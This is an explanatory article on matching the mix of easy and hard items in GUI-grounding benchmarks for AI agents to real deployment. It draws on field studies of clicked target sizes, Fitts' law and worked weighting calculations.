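# Matching the difficulty of benchmark items to the tasks AI agents meet in deployment

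## Why the mix of easy and hard items decides the score

A benchmark for an AI system is a fixed set of test cases, or items, and the system's score is usually the share of items it gets right. The score depends on how well the system does on each kind of item and on how many items of each kind the benchmark's makers included. The same system therefore scores lower on a benchmark full of hard items than on one full of easy items, and both scores may differ from its success rate in real use. Matching a benchmark's difficulty to deployment means choosing or weighting its items so that the average score on the benchmark is close to the average in real use.

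The problem arises wherever people average test results. It is easiest to study in agents that operate graphical interfaces, because the buttons, links and menus they click have measurable sizes and positions.

### From a screenshot to a scored click

Such an agent works in a loop, described in *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer's program sends the model a task, and the model returns a request for a screenshot. After receiving the screenshot, the model returns an action, such as a left click at [512, 742], which is 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 pixels down from the top. The model has to work out this position from the pixels in the image. The program carries out the click and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model returns text with no further action.

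*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) treats this step as a separate skill called GUI grounding, which means turning an instruction such as "press Save" into the screen position of the right target. The paper's benchmark, OSWorld-G, has 564 items, most of which consist of a screenshot, an instruction and a rectangle that annotators drew around the target. A click inside the rectangle counts as correct, and any click outside it counts as wrong, however close it is.

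That rule is slightly too strict, because web pages often offer the same action in several places. In an online shop, a product's photograph and name usually open the same page, but an annotator draws a rectangle around only one of them. In *Right Click, Wrong Box*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the clicks of three grounding models in two live web applications and compared the effect of each click with that of a click on the target. Of the clicks that fell outside the rectangle, about one in five on a code-hosting site and one in three in a shop had the intended effect. On ScreenSpot-v2, a common benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens, they estimated that the rule undercounts successful clicks by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. That matters when models are closely matched, since the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points across 29 papers,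 but it is small compared with the effect that changing the mix of easy and hard items can have.

Agents can operate a computer without clicking on coordinates. OpenAI also offers developers tools that let a model read a web page's text and interface controls directly, and for GPT-6 Astra it recommends letting the model write code that operates the interface. A button's width in pixels hardly matters to an agent that selects the button by its label in the page's code. Findings about target size therefore apply to agents that return coordinates, while the calculation of how the mix of easy and hard items affects the score applies to any agent.

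### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose someone sorts a benchmark's items into strata. A stratum is a group of items alike in the features that affect difficulty, such as one band of target sizes. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for each stratum's share of the items, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the agent's accuracy in it. The score is then

S = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ.

The shares p make up the benchmark mix. The deployment distribution is the set of shares q₁ to qₖ, which measure how often each kind of task or target occurs in real use. Success in real use is the same sum with q in place of p. The benchmark accuracies apply there only if the items in each stratum are about as hard as the real tasks they represent.

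An agent that hits 95% of large targets and 60% of small ones scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% on a benchmark where 10% of the targets are small. If 90% are small, the same agent scores 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 60 = 63.5%, which is 28 points lower. A second agent that is weaker on large targets and stronger on small ones could rank above or below the first, depending on the mix.

| | Large targets | Small targets | Score with 10% small | Score with 90% small |
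|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 63.5% |
| Agent B | 85% | 75% | 84.0% | 76.0% |

Agent A leads on one benchmark and agent B on the other. They tie when small targets make up 40% of the items. If A had been better in both strata, no mix could have put B ahead, so the mix decides the order of two systems only when each is stronger in a different stratum.

Real systems do cross in this way. *Seg2Click* (2026), a paper on a grounding model, sorts the 1,581 items of ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, into three groups by the target's share of the screen area. With a base model of 4 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, the system got 21 more items right in the middle group, 6 fewer among the smallest targets and 9 fewer among the largest. The overall score rose by 6 items, or about 0.4 points, because the middle group holds 1,062 items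 and the other two only 259 and 260. If each group had counted for a third of the score, the score would have fallen by about 1.3 points on the same predictions. Differences this small may be partly noise, but the example still shows that the mix of items can determine whether a new version scores higher or lower than the old one.

The same thing happens in a task other than clicking. *Right Family, Wrong Skill* (2026) compares search methods that fetch skills for agents. One method leads when the queries that the study labels "source-role" have zero weight, and another leads when they have half the weight or more, even though the methods' predictions stay the same.

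In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much a change in the mix of easy and hard items can alter the gap between two models. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and define the distance W between two mixes as the average distance items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. Let L be the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along the scale. Then the gap on the benchmark and the gap under the intended mix differ by at most L × W. If the gap under the intended mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

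In the table, Agent A's lead falls from +10 points on large targets to −15 on small ones. With large targets at 0 on the scale and small ones at 1, L is 25 if the lead changes evenly. If 10% of targets in use are small, against 90% in the benchmark, turning one mix into the other moves 80% of the items the whole length of the scale, so W is 0.8 and the bound is 20 points. Agent A's real lead is 7.5 points, well under the bound, and the benchmark does reverse it. If 30% of the benchmark's targets were small, W would be 0.2 and the bound 5 points, so A would stay ahead, by 84.5% to 82%.

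Sun and colleagues also measured how unevenly existing benchmarks spread their items across levels of difficulty. For 25 popular benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics to medicine, they estimated each item's difficulty from which models solved it and how able those models were overall. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale to be spread evenly over it. An even spread is the paper's default for evaluators who know nothing about the intended use. The mathematical argument for it depends on that assumption. If two models may differ anywhere on the scale, an even spread is the only mix that preserves their average difference even in the worst case. Evaluators who know how often each kind of task occurs have no reason to prefer an even spread. The result therefore shows that many of the benchmarks lean heavily towards some level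 of difficulty, but not how far any of them differs from the mix of tasks in actual use.

### A measure of difficulty made for people

Sorting items into strata requires some idea of what makes a target hard. Research on human-computer interaction has had one for pointing since the 1950s. Fitts' law, which the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed in 1954, predicts how long a person takes to move to a target:

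movement time = a + b × log2(distance / width + 1).

The distance runs from the starting point to the target, and the width is the target's size along the line of movement. Researchers find the constants a and b by experiment for each pointing device. The logarithm is the index of difficulty. MacKenzie (1992) explains in *Fitts' Law as a Research and Design Tool in Human-Computer Interaction* that the index is measured in bits because the law models movement by analogy to the transmission of information.

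For a button 20 pixels wide at a distance of 300 pixels, the index is log2(300 / 20 + 1) = log2(16) = 4 bits. *Fitts' Throughput and the Remarkable Case of Touch-based Target Selection* (MacKenzie, 2015) cites rates of 3.7 to 4.9 bits per second for people using a mouse, so this movement would take roughly a second.

The index of difficulty suits agents poorly as a way to define strata, though it is a natural candidate. It was made to predict human movement time, whereas a grounding benchmark records hits and misses. An agent that returns coordinates doesn't move a pointer across the screen, so the distance term has no obvious counterpart. The index also depends only on the ratio of distance to width, so it doesn't reflect a target's absolute size. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 display,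 which shrinks to about 5 pixels when a developer reduces the screenshot to 1280 × 720. Every distance shrinks by the same factor, so the index doesn't change. Yet Anthropic found that click accuracy falls as targets get smaller. Large and medium controls were reliable, while checkboxes, small toggles and dropdown arrows were less so. Only tests on agents can show which features make a target hard for them.

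### Three purposes and the mixes they need

The right mix of easy and hard items depends on the benchmark's purpose. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network through which nine countries and the European Union develop methods for testing AI, states that the purpose of an evaluation "shapes every decision that follows". The purpose determines what statisticians call the estimand, the quantity that a score is supposed to estimate, such as success over a stated population of tasks.

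To predict performance in use, a benchmark needs the same mix of easy and hard items as deployment, however dull the easy ones are, or weights that correct for the difference. The frequencies must come from actual use, not from a catalogue of task types. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives the example of a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the way on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. The long spans stand for regions where a model's knowledge is sparse, and Gans concludes that users meet weak spots more often than a benchmark average suggests. This conclusion assumes that tasks fall evenly over the whole space. People who mostly press large, easy-to-hit buttons would meet the weak spots less often than a catalogue of controls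 implies, so field data on real targets are needed.

To rank agents, a benchmark needs items that some agents pass and others fail. A Save button that every agent hits adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help rank them, and neither does an item that every agent misses. NAAIMES therefore warns that benchmarks that are too easy or too hard are of no use for comparison. Some evaluators give harder items more weight. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computing infrastructure, gives each check within a task a weight of (1 − p) + 0.1, where p is the proportion of recorded attempts that passed it. An attempt that passes seven of eight checks and fails the hardest would score 0.875 with equal weights, but scores about 0.53 with these. This widens the spread between agents, as intended, but the weights depend on the results of the agents tested, so a different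 set of agents would have produced different weights. An operator also can't learn from either score how often the agent will finish the job.

The best mix for finding failures favors items that models are likely to get wrong. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) has 500 items each on spreadsheets, text documents and professional applications, with targets as small as a divider 1 to 3 pixels thick or the gap between two letters. Claude Opus 5 scored 98.8% on spreadsheets, 81.2% on professional applications and 63.2% on text. Its average of 81.1%, and its place behind Claude Fable 5, which averaged 83.2%, depend on weighting the three kinds equally. If 90% of an office's clicks were spreadsheet work of the kind tested and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, Opus would lead by 96.1% to 95.4%. The benchmark is most useful for its results on specific kinds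 of item. For instance, none of the leading general-purpose models got more than half of the items right when they had to place the cursor just before, just after or between words.

A benchmark that serves one of these purposes well can look faulty when judged by another. Xie and colleagues object that ScreenSpot-Pro makes its items hard through extreme resolutions "that rarely occur in typical computing environments". This objection is fair if the benchmark is meant to forecast everyday performance, but much less convincing if it is meant to find weaknesses, since rarity is then no reason to leave an item out.

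Careful statistical analysis of a benchmark's own items does not correct for a mix of easy and hard items that differs from deployment. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse: accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider error margins because they account for the chance that the benchmark could have contained other questions, so two models can differ clearly on the first but not on the second. But if 90% of a benchmark's targets are small, 90% of the targets in a wider population that resembles it are also small. Success on the tasks agents meet in deployment is a third quantity, and estimating it requires information from outside the benchmark.

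Weighting a benchmark's items so that its score predicts success in use requires comparing each stratum's share of the benchmark with its share in use. A set of items chosen because models fail them can make a capable agent look incapable, but an average weighted by how often tasks occur can hide a rare failure that does serious harm.

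## How large real interface targets are and where they lie

To weight a benchmark by target size, an evaluator needs to know what share of real clicks goes to targets of each size. Producing that distribution takes four steps: record the clicks, recover the rectangle each click had to hit, express every rectangle in the same unit, and count the clicks on each size. Researchers in human-computer interaction developed methods for the first two steps, mostly between 2005 and 2013. They wanted to know whether Fitts' law holds outside the laboratory, so they published much more about movement speed than about target size.

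### From a log of clicks to a distribution of sizes

A program running in the background can easily record the time and pointer position of each mouse click, but it is harder to establish what the user meant to click. In a laboratory, the experimenter highlights a target and so knows what the participant is aiming at, but a log of everyday use shows only where and when the user clicked. Evans and Wobbrock, who described a logging program for Windows in *Input Observer* (2011), saw this as a major challenge.

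Most researchers recovered the rectangle through the operating system's accessibility interface, which gives screen readers the type, position and size of each control. A browser extension can take the same information from a web page's layout. An image-recognition model can find the controls in a screenshot, or people can draw boxes around them by hand. The method affects both the sizes in the data and the number of clicks recovered. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) reports that many programs support the accessibility interface poorly or not at all, and that it sometimes returns the panel or window around a button instead of the button. When that happens, the logged target is much too large.

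Most of these studies measure a target by its smaller dimension, so a text link 200 pixels wide and 17 pixels high counts as a 17-pixel target. This suits clicking agents too, because a click has to fall within both dimensions and the smaller one leaves less room for error. Area would be a worse measure, since a long thin link can have the same area as a square button that is easier to click.

The last step, counting by clicks, can change the result substantially. Suppose a program displays 30 toolbar icons, each 20 pixels high, and one search box 40 pixels high. Small targets make up 97% of the targets on the screen, but if half of the user's clicks go to the search box, small targets receive only 50% of the clicks. The deployment distribution is a distribution over clicks, so estimating it requires some record of use as well as screenshots.

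### What 24 people clicked on

*Fitts' Law in the Wild* (Chapuis, Blanch and Beaudouin-Lafon, 2007) is still the largest field study of clicked targets. The researchers installed logging programs on 24 people's Linux and Mac computers and left them running for several weeks to several months. The participants, 20 men and 4 women, were students, colleagues and engineers, all expert users. Some used more than one machine or pointing device, which gave 36 configurations.

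The raw logs recorded the pointer continuously, so the researchers had to cut them into separate movements. Each movement ended when the user pressed a button. It began after the last pause that was longer than 300 milliseconds and more than 10 pixels from the click. The 10-pixel rule allowed for people's habit of pausing on a target before they press. It also removed very short movements, such as a shift from one tiny arrow to the one beside it.

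This produced 2,129,523 movements. For 470,458 of them, or 22%, the researchers knew the type and size of the target with reasonable confidence. Most of these targets were about 20 pixels on their shorter side, which was typical of buttons, title bars and scrollbars at the time.

The index of difficulty had two peaks, near 1 and near 5 bits. At an index of 1, the pointer starts one target-width away, which is 20 pixels for a 20-pixel target. Pop-up menus produce many of these movements because they open next to the pointer. At an index of 5, the distance is 31 widths, or 620 pixels for the same target. The two peaks therefore reflect short and long pointer movements by people, and both can end on a target of the same size. An agent that returns coordinates makes neither movement, so the useful figure for a grounding benchmark is the target's width of 20 pixels.

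The study gives less detail about where targets lie, because it reports the distances and directions of pointer movements rather than positions on the screen. Movements ran horizontally and vertically more often than diagonally, for some kinds of control because of where they sit, such as the menu bar along the top of a Mac screen. People with two screens made almost all their clicks on one of them. Targets at the edge of the screen were about 146 milliseconds faster to click than others, because the pointer stops at the edge and the user can't overshoot. This makes an edge target effectively much larger than it looks for a person, but it doesn't help an agent, since a coordinate a few pixels below a menu item still misses.

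On the Mac machines, 77% of left mouse button actions were single clicks, 16% were drags and 4% were double clicks, and the Linux figures were similar. A benchmark made entirely of single clicks therefore leaves out about a quarter of what people do with the left button. A drag needs two accurate positions, where the user presses the button and where the user releases it, but the study recorded the control only at the first.

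The half a million clicks come from few people and are unevenly spread among them. Summed across configurations, one Mac user supplied 91,595 of the clicks with known targets, almost a fifth of the total. That user and one Linux user together supplied 30%. Pooling all the clicks therefore weights the distribution towards the software that these two people happened to use. An evaluator who wants to describe a typical user should compute the distribution for each person and then average over people. Pooling is the better choice for describing an organization's total workload, provided that its heaviest users resemble those in the sample.

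### What 520 screens display

Ben Akouche and colleagues wanted to build pointing aids that work in every program, such as a cursor that always selects the nearest control. This required a model that finds every control in a screenshot, so the team assembled 520 screenshots to train one, with 130 each from Windows, Ubuntu Linux, macOS and the web. The screenshots show system settings, file browsers, office programs, code editors and sites such as Amazon and Wikipedia. Annotators drew boxes around 37,919 controls, or widgets, with an average of 73 per screenshot, a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 252.

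The boxes are reliable. When three other people relabelled 15 of the screenshots under the same rules, their boxes matched the originals with an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 means they found exactly the same widgets. Under these rules, annotators drew each box one pixel outside the widget's visible edge, which makes each side about two pixels longer.

The median widget's smaller side was about 9 pixels after the researchers shrank each screenshot to 640 pixels wide, the image width the model takes. Converting that figure back to screen pixels requires the screenshot's original width, which differed between platforms.

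| Screenshots | Most common width | Enlargement from 640 | Size on screen of a 9-pixel widget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 1440 px | 2.25 | 20 px |
| Windows and Linux | 2560 px | 4 | 36 px |
| macOS | 2880 px | 4.5 | 41 px |

The median of 9 pixels is taken across all four platforms, so no row of the table gives the true median for its own platform. The table still shows how much a size in pixels depends on the screen. A Mac display 2880 pixels wide normally uses two physical pixels in each direction for every design unit, the unit in which designers specify a button's size, so the 41 physical pixels are about 20 design units. On Windows and Linux, users choose the scaling. At 150%, a widget 36 physical pixels high would be 24 units high.

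After conversion, the typical widget displayed in 2026 is close in size to the typical target clicked in 2007, at roughly 20 units. This suggests that basic controls have not changed much in size and that the older click data is not too outdated to use. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because it compares displayed widgets with clicked targets and is exact only for the web width. Two distributions with the same typical value can also have very different shares of tiny targets, which matter most for a benchmark's difficulty.

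### The unit that matters to an agent

The physical size of a pixel affects how people point at targets. In *Size matters*, Kostakos and O'Neill (2008) compared a small display, a standard desktop display and a large one. People were fastest on the standard display. They most often stopped short of the target on the small display and most often went past it on the large one. Studies of people therefore need to report the display as well as the number of pixels.

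The relevant size of a target for an agent is its size in pixels in the resized screenshot that the model receives. The median in *TargetFinder*, 9 pixels out of 640, is 1.4% of the screen's width, so a widget of that size measures 18 pixels in a screenshot reduced to 1280 pixels wide, whether it came from a web page or a high-resolution Mac. At that screenshot width, a 20-pixel button from the older study measures 20 pixels if the original screen was 1280 pixels wide, but 16 if it was 1600.

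For every click, an evaluator should therefore record the target's size in screen pixels, the size of the full screen, and the size of the image sent to the model. If the agent can zoom in on part of the screen before it clicks, the evaluator should record the size of the enlarged image. The evaluator can then use the same log for agents that receive screenshots of different sizes. Without these measurements, a group labelled "under 20 pixels" may mix buttons that are easy to click on one display with buttons that are barely visible on another.

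### Links in web browsers

Browsers give researchers better access to targets than most desktop programs do, but the two best-known browser studies provide little data on how target sizes are distributed. For *Accurate Measurements of Pointing Performance from In Situ Observations*, Gajos, Reinecke and Herrmann (2012) gave 18 people aged 19 to 64 a Firefox extension and collected data for about four weeks. When someone clicked on a link, an input field or another element with a recognizable tag, the extension recorded its type, size and position. Clicks elsewhere on the page were unusable because the extension could not determine whether they had hit a control.

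The researchers also discarded movements during which the pointer left the page, the user switched tabs or a new page loaded. This left 5,085 movements from natural use, about ten per person per day. That was enough for their purpose, which was to measure people's pointing ability from deliberate movements. As a sample of targets, however, it would leave out buttons built from elements without a standard tag, which modern web applications often use.

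In *Exploring Fitts' Law in Web Browsing*, Zheng and Wang placed a script on an internet forum and recorded the mouse movements of 1,047 users, many more participants than in the desktop study. Nearly all the targets on the forum were text links in vertical lists, so they analysed only those. They assigned every link a size of 17 pixels, the height of the text, instead of measuring each one, and calculated the index of difficulty from that. This size is close to the 20 pixels of the desktop study, but it is a single constant from one site's design, and they don't argue that the site is representative. The study can show how far people moved to reach a link, but not how much links differ in size.

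### Touchscreens and size guidelines

The best-known large touchscreen dataset also does not measure the sizes of real targets. For *100,000,000 Taps* (2011), Henze, Rukzio and Boll released an Android game in which players had to touch circles. They collected more than 120 million touches from 91,731 installations, calculated error rates by circle size and screen position, and found that touches were systematically offset from the targets. But they chose the sizes and positions of the circles themselves, so their data can show how often people miss a target of a given size, but not how often an ordinary app requires them to hit one.

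UXmatters' *Design for Fingers, Touch, and People, Part 3* (2017) states that people prefer to touch the center of the screen and do so whenever they have the choice. It advises designers to put the main actions in the middle half to two-thirds of the screen and the controls that open secondary screens along the top and bottom. If designers follow this advice, a phone benchmark that samples controls evenly from the whole display will overrepresent the tabs and menu buttons at the edges. The size of this excess depends on the apps, and measuring it would require a log of taps.

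Benchmark designers without such a log may be tempted to use published size rules instead. Version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, sets a minimum target size of 24 by 24 CSS pixels. Browsers scale CSS pixels to the display, so on many phones and laptops each one covers two or more physical pixels in each direction. For Android, Google recommends targets of at least 48 by 48 density-independent pixels, a similar scaled unit.

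These numbers are design guidelines, not measurements of existing interfaces. The web rule also exempts links within a sentence and small buttons with enough empty space around them from the 24-pixel minimum. The 17-pixel forum links and the typical web widget, at about 20 pixels, would both need an exemption to comply. An evaluator who assumed that all web targets measure at least 24 pixels would exclude many real ones.

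Target sizes on phones are also harder to measure from a screenshot, because the region that responds to a finger is often larger than the picture that marks it. Tapping anywhere in a list row, for example, may have the same effect as tapping the small icon at its end. The app's description of its layout gives the responsive region more reliably than the pixels do. When Ben Akouche and colleagues tried their model, trained on desktop screens, on 100 phone screenshots, it found only 35% of the widgets, compared with 84% on desktop and web screens.

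### Which targets are missing

Every method of recovering target rectangles fails for some clicks. Chapuis and colleagues identified the target for 22% of movements. Summing their configurations gives about 12% on Linux and 42% on the Mac, and the rate for individual configurations ranged from 3% to 63%. On Linux, the logging program could always record window frames and taskbar buttons, but it could record controls inside a program only if that program used one particular toolkit.

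Later work on Windows did better. In 2010, Hurst, Hudson and Mankoff found that the accessibility interface correctly identified 74% of 1,355 targets in eight popular programs. Combining it with computer vision and machine learning raised this to 89%. According to Ben Akouche and colleagues, Evans and Wobbrock reached 67% with a newer Windows interface and then paid online workers to label the targets. The three workers who looked at each image agreed only about 40% of the time. The percentages in these studies don't measure exactly the same thing, since some refer to all movements and others to a chosen set of targets, but none of the studies produced a complete record.

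The missing clicks are not a random sample, so their absence biases the data as well as reducing precision. When someone clicks inside a document, the accessibility interface returns the whole text area, although the person may have been aiming at the gap between two letters. Chapuis and colleagues therefore left such clicks out of the set with known targets, and they expected real use to contain more difficult movements than their data show. The gap between two letters is a target about one character wide, often less than 10 pixels, so leaving these clicks out removes some of the smallest targets. Agents also do badly on these targets, as the text items in Sacco and colleagues' PointerBench showed.

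Some clicks in a text area need less precision. Someone who clicks in an empty message box only has to hit the box, which may be hundreds of pixels wide. The missing clicks therefore include some of the largest targets as well as the smallest, and we can't tell from their number alone which kind is more common.

The published totals confirm that clicks with unknown targets differ from the others. Movements with a known target covered 371 pixels on average, while the rest covered 298. The known-target movements were longer on both systems, averaging 418 pixels against 293 on Linux and 346 against 313 on the Mac. These figures measure distance, not target size, but clicks that differ in distance are unlikely to be a random sample with respect to size.

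Recognizing controls from pixels avoids the accessibility interface but introduces its own bias against small controls. The standard version of the *TargetFinder* model found 84% of all widgets in its test screenshots, 70% of those in the smaller half, 60% of the smallest three-tenths, and only 30% of the smallest tenth. In a log built from its detections, the smallest tenth of widgets would make up about 4% of the total. Larger input images helped a great deal with small widgets, so a model used to measure sizes should run at high resolution, even though this makes it slower. The detection rates can also be used to correct the counts. If a model finds 30% of the widgets in a group, each one it finds can count as about three.

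The training data have the same gap for text as the older logs. Annotators drew one box around each paragraph or block of code, with separate boxes only for the links inside it, so positions between characters don't appear as widgets.

Filtering removes more clicks. Zheng and Wang report that Evans and Wobbrock used only about 11% of the pointing data they collected, because they wanted measurements as clean as those from a laboratory. This is sensible for a study of motor skill but harmful for estimating a distribution of targets, since hesitant and indirect movements may well be more common when the target is small or hard to find.

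The choice of participants also affects the target sizes recorded. In *Distinguishing Users By Pointing Performance in Laboratory and Real-World Tasks*, Hurst, Hudson and colleagues (2013) followed 16 people over nine months, including older adults with arthritis and people with motor impairments. The able-bodied participants selected smaller targets than the others. The 24 computer experts therefore probably clicked on smaller targets than the general public would, while the loss of text positions biases the data toward larger targets. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

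### How to bound the missing part

An evaluator can still bound the share of clicks that went to small targets when some clicks have no known target. Let r be the share of clicks with a known target, and s the share of those clicks that went to small targets. The true share is at least r × s, if none of the other clicks went to small targets, and at most r × s + (1 − r), if all of them did.

Suppose 20% of the known targets are small. The table shows the limits for three values of r, chosen to match the recovery rates of 22%, 74% and 89% in the studies. The last column applies these limits to agent A from the previous section, which hits 95% of large targets and 60% of small ones.

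| Clicks with a known target | True share of small targets | Agent A's success in use |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 4% to 82% | 66% to 93% |
| 74% | 15% to 41% | 81% to 90% |
| 89% | 18% to 29% | 85% to 89% |

With 22% of the targets known, the limits are so wide that the log provides almost no information about the agent's success. With 89% known, they are narrow enough for many purposes. The calculation assumes that the known rectangles are correct, so an evaluator should check a sample of those too, especially where the accessibility interface returned a suspiciously large one.

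Labelling some of the missing clicks by hand narrows the limits much faster than improving the software. Suppose that in the worst case in the table, with 22% of clicks known, the evaluator draws 200 of the remaining clicks at random, checks the screenshots and finds that 90 (45%) went to small targets. The estimate for all clicks is then 0.22 × 20% + 0.78 × 45% = 39.5%. Labelling only 200 clicks gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way, so agent A's success lies between about 79% and 83%. The margin would be wider if most of the 200 came from a few users.

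In the earlier example, agents A and B tied when 40% of the targets were small. An estimate of 39.5% is close enough to that point that they would do about equally well, at roughly 81% each. Neither this estimate nor a few hundred more labels could show which agent is better, but a buyer may only need to know that they are about equal.

The labelling needs clear rules, given how little the online workers agreed. Text is the hardest case. It helps to put clicks that place the cursor at a particular point in their own group, separate from clicks that only activate a text box. The size of a cursor position can be computed from the font, so the labeller only has to decide which kind of click it was. The next action often shows this. For example, a person who then inserts a single letter in the middle of a word was aiming at the gap between two letters.

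### Human clicks as a stand-in for an agent's

All of these studies observed people, and an agent given the same task may click on different things. Many of the 20-pixel targets in the study by Chapuis and colleagues were title bars and scrollbars. An agent with a scroll command doesn't need to drag a scrollbar, and one that works in a single full-size window rarely moves or resizes it. The Linux data overlap even less with an agent's targets, because the logging program recorded window frames more reliably than the buttons inside programs.

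Agents can also skip clicks that people make. They can press a keyboard shortcut instead of opening a menu, type an address instead of following links, or, with the tools that OpenAI offers, operate the page through code. Expert users take some of the same shortcuts, so they are a better model for agents than novices are. The clicks that remain will be harder than a person's if the agent uses code for easy, well-labelled buttons and clicks by coordinates only on drawings, maps and old programs, but easier if it uses the keyboard to avoid small menus. Because the effect depends on the agent and its tools, no general correction from human to agent clicks is possible.

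Weighting human data by type of control can partly correct for differences between what people and agents click. The sizes within each type, such as buttons, links, checkboxes and text positions, come from the human data. The share of the agent's clicks that goes to each type comes from a few hundred recorded runs of the agent. Multiplying the two and summing over the types gives an estimate for the agent. This assumes, for example, that the agent's checkboxes are about as large as people's. That is plausible if both use the same software, and much more plausible than assuming that agents and people click on checkboxes equally often.

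The best source of data on an agent's targets is a log of its own clicks in deployment, but such a log can undercount small targets. Chapuis and colleagues treated the control under the pointer as the target, so they counted every click as a hit. This causes little error for skilled people, who rarely miss and quickly correct themselves. An agent misses more often, especially on small targets. If 40% of agent A's intended targets are small, the small targets it hits make up 24% of all its targets, and the large ones it hits make up 57%. A log of its hits would show the share of small targets as 24 / 81, or about 30%, and would make the job look easier than it is.

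The log should therefore record what the agent intended to click, which an evaluator can often learn from the text the model produces before the action or from the next successful click. It should also mark repeated attempts. An agent that misses a checkbox three times before hitting it produces four clicks for one target. Counting all four would give extra weight to the targets the agent finds hardest, and the worse it performs, the greater that weight would be. Counting only the first attempt at each target avoids this.

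## What makes a target hard for an agent

Before comparing a log of clicks with a benchmark, an evaluator has to sort the targets in both into strata. Targets differ in size, position, type and surroundings, and sorting by all of these would leave most strata nearly empty. A feature is worth using only if the agent's accuracy varies with it and its distribution differs between the benchmark and real use.

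For a feature with two values, it is easy to calculate the cost of leaving it out. Suppose icons make up a share p of the benchmark's targets and a share q of the targets in use, and the agent is d points less accurate on icons than on other targets. Other things being equal, the benchmark score then exceeds success in use by

(q − p) × d.

If a feature that lowers an agent's success rate by 20 percentage points is present in 38% of benchmark items but 58% of deployment tasks, the difference makes the benchmark score 4 points too high. The evaluator can ignore the feature if it is equally common in both or has no effect on success. Evaluators can then use field data to estimate how common the feature is in deployment, and test agents to measure its effect.

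### Why people miss

Fitts' law predicts how long a movement takes, not how often it fails. Wobbrock, Cutrell and colleagues (2008), in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*, derived a formula for failures from it. By convention, the time that Fitts' law predicts is the time at which people miss about 4% of targets. People who move faster than that scatter their clicks more widely, as if they were aiming at a larger target. If the clicks form a bell curve around the target's center, the probability of a miss is

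1 − erf(z / √2), with z = 2.066 × (width / distance) × (2^((t − a) / b) − 1).

Here t is the time the person actually takes, a and b are the constants of Fitts' law, and erf(z / √2) is the share of a bell curve that lies within z standard deviations of its center. For a button 20 pixels wide at a distance of 300 pixels, with a = 100 milliseconds and b = 200 milliseconds per bit, Fitts' law predicts a time of 900 milliseconds. A person who takes that long misses 4% of the time. If the same person takes only 700 milliseconds, they miss about a third of the time.

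To test the formula, the researchers had 16 people click on bars 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide in time with a metronome, with beats set at intervals of 40% to 130% of each person's predicted time. Across 90 combinations of width, distance and speed, the predictions accounted for 96% of the variation in error rates. However, width affected errors more than distance did, whereas under the formula halving the width has the same effect as doubling the distance. Even for people, then, a target's size is a better guide to difficulty than its distance when difficulty is measured by hits and misses instead of time.

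One model of finger tapping has no distance term. *Skewed Dual Normal Distribution Model* (Kasahara, Yamanaka and Miyashita, 2026) extends an earlier formula in which the variance of taps along one dimension is σ² = aW² + b, where W is the target's size and a and b are constants fitted to touch data. The aW² term reflects people's looser aim at large targets, and b is the finger's imprecision, which stays the same however small the target is. The probability of a hit in that dimension is erf(W / (2√2 σ)), and multiplying the results for width and height gives the probability of hitting a rectangle. With invented constants of a = 0.01 and b = 1 square millimeter, people would hit a 10-millimeter square almost every time, a 3-millimeter square 72% of the time and a 2-millimeter square 45% of the time.

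The extension covers targets near the edge of a phone's screen, where taps no longer scatter evenly around the target's center. In three experiments, people hit rectangular targets more often when the target touched the edge, apparently because they tapped the target and the edge together. Earlier studies had found that edges made tapping harder. Kasahara and colleagues suggest that the raised frames and round targets in those studies discouraged people from using the edge. The effect of position on people therefore depends on the shape of the phone's case, which an agent never touches.

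Neither formula can set the strata for an agent, because an agent doesn't move a hand to the target. But the constant b has a rough counterpart in models, which also have some imprecision that doesn't shrink as the target gets smaller.

### Why models miss

That imprecision comes partly from how a model takes in an image. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built the grounding system in *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that cuts a screenshot into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and merges them in groups of four. Each unit that the language model receives covers 28 × 28 pixels, so a 20-pixel button can fit inside one. Shakeel, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedSPOT* that a target smaller than a patch has no clear representation of its own, so a model can find the right area but not the target's exact position within it.

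Wu and colleagues' system gives each patch of the screenshot a probability of containing the target. It got 46.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro items right when it clicked the center of the most probable patch, and 56.3% when it clicked the average position of that patch and its neighbors, weighted by probability. The model and the items were the same, so the gain of nearly 10 points came from greater precision within an area the model had already found. The figure doesn't apply directly to models that write their coordinates as text, because they don't pick the center of a patch in this way.

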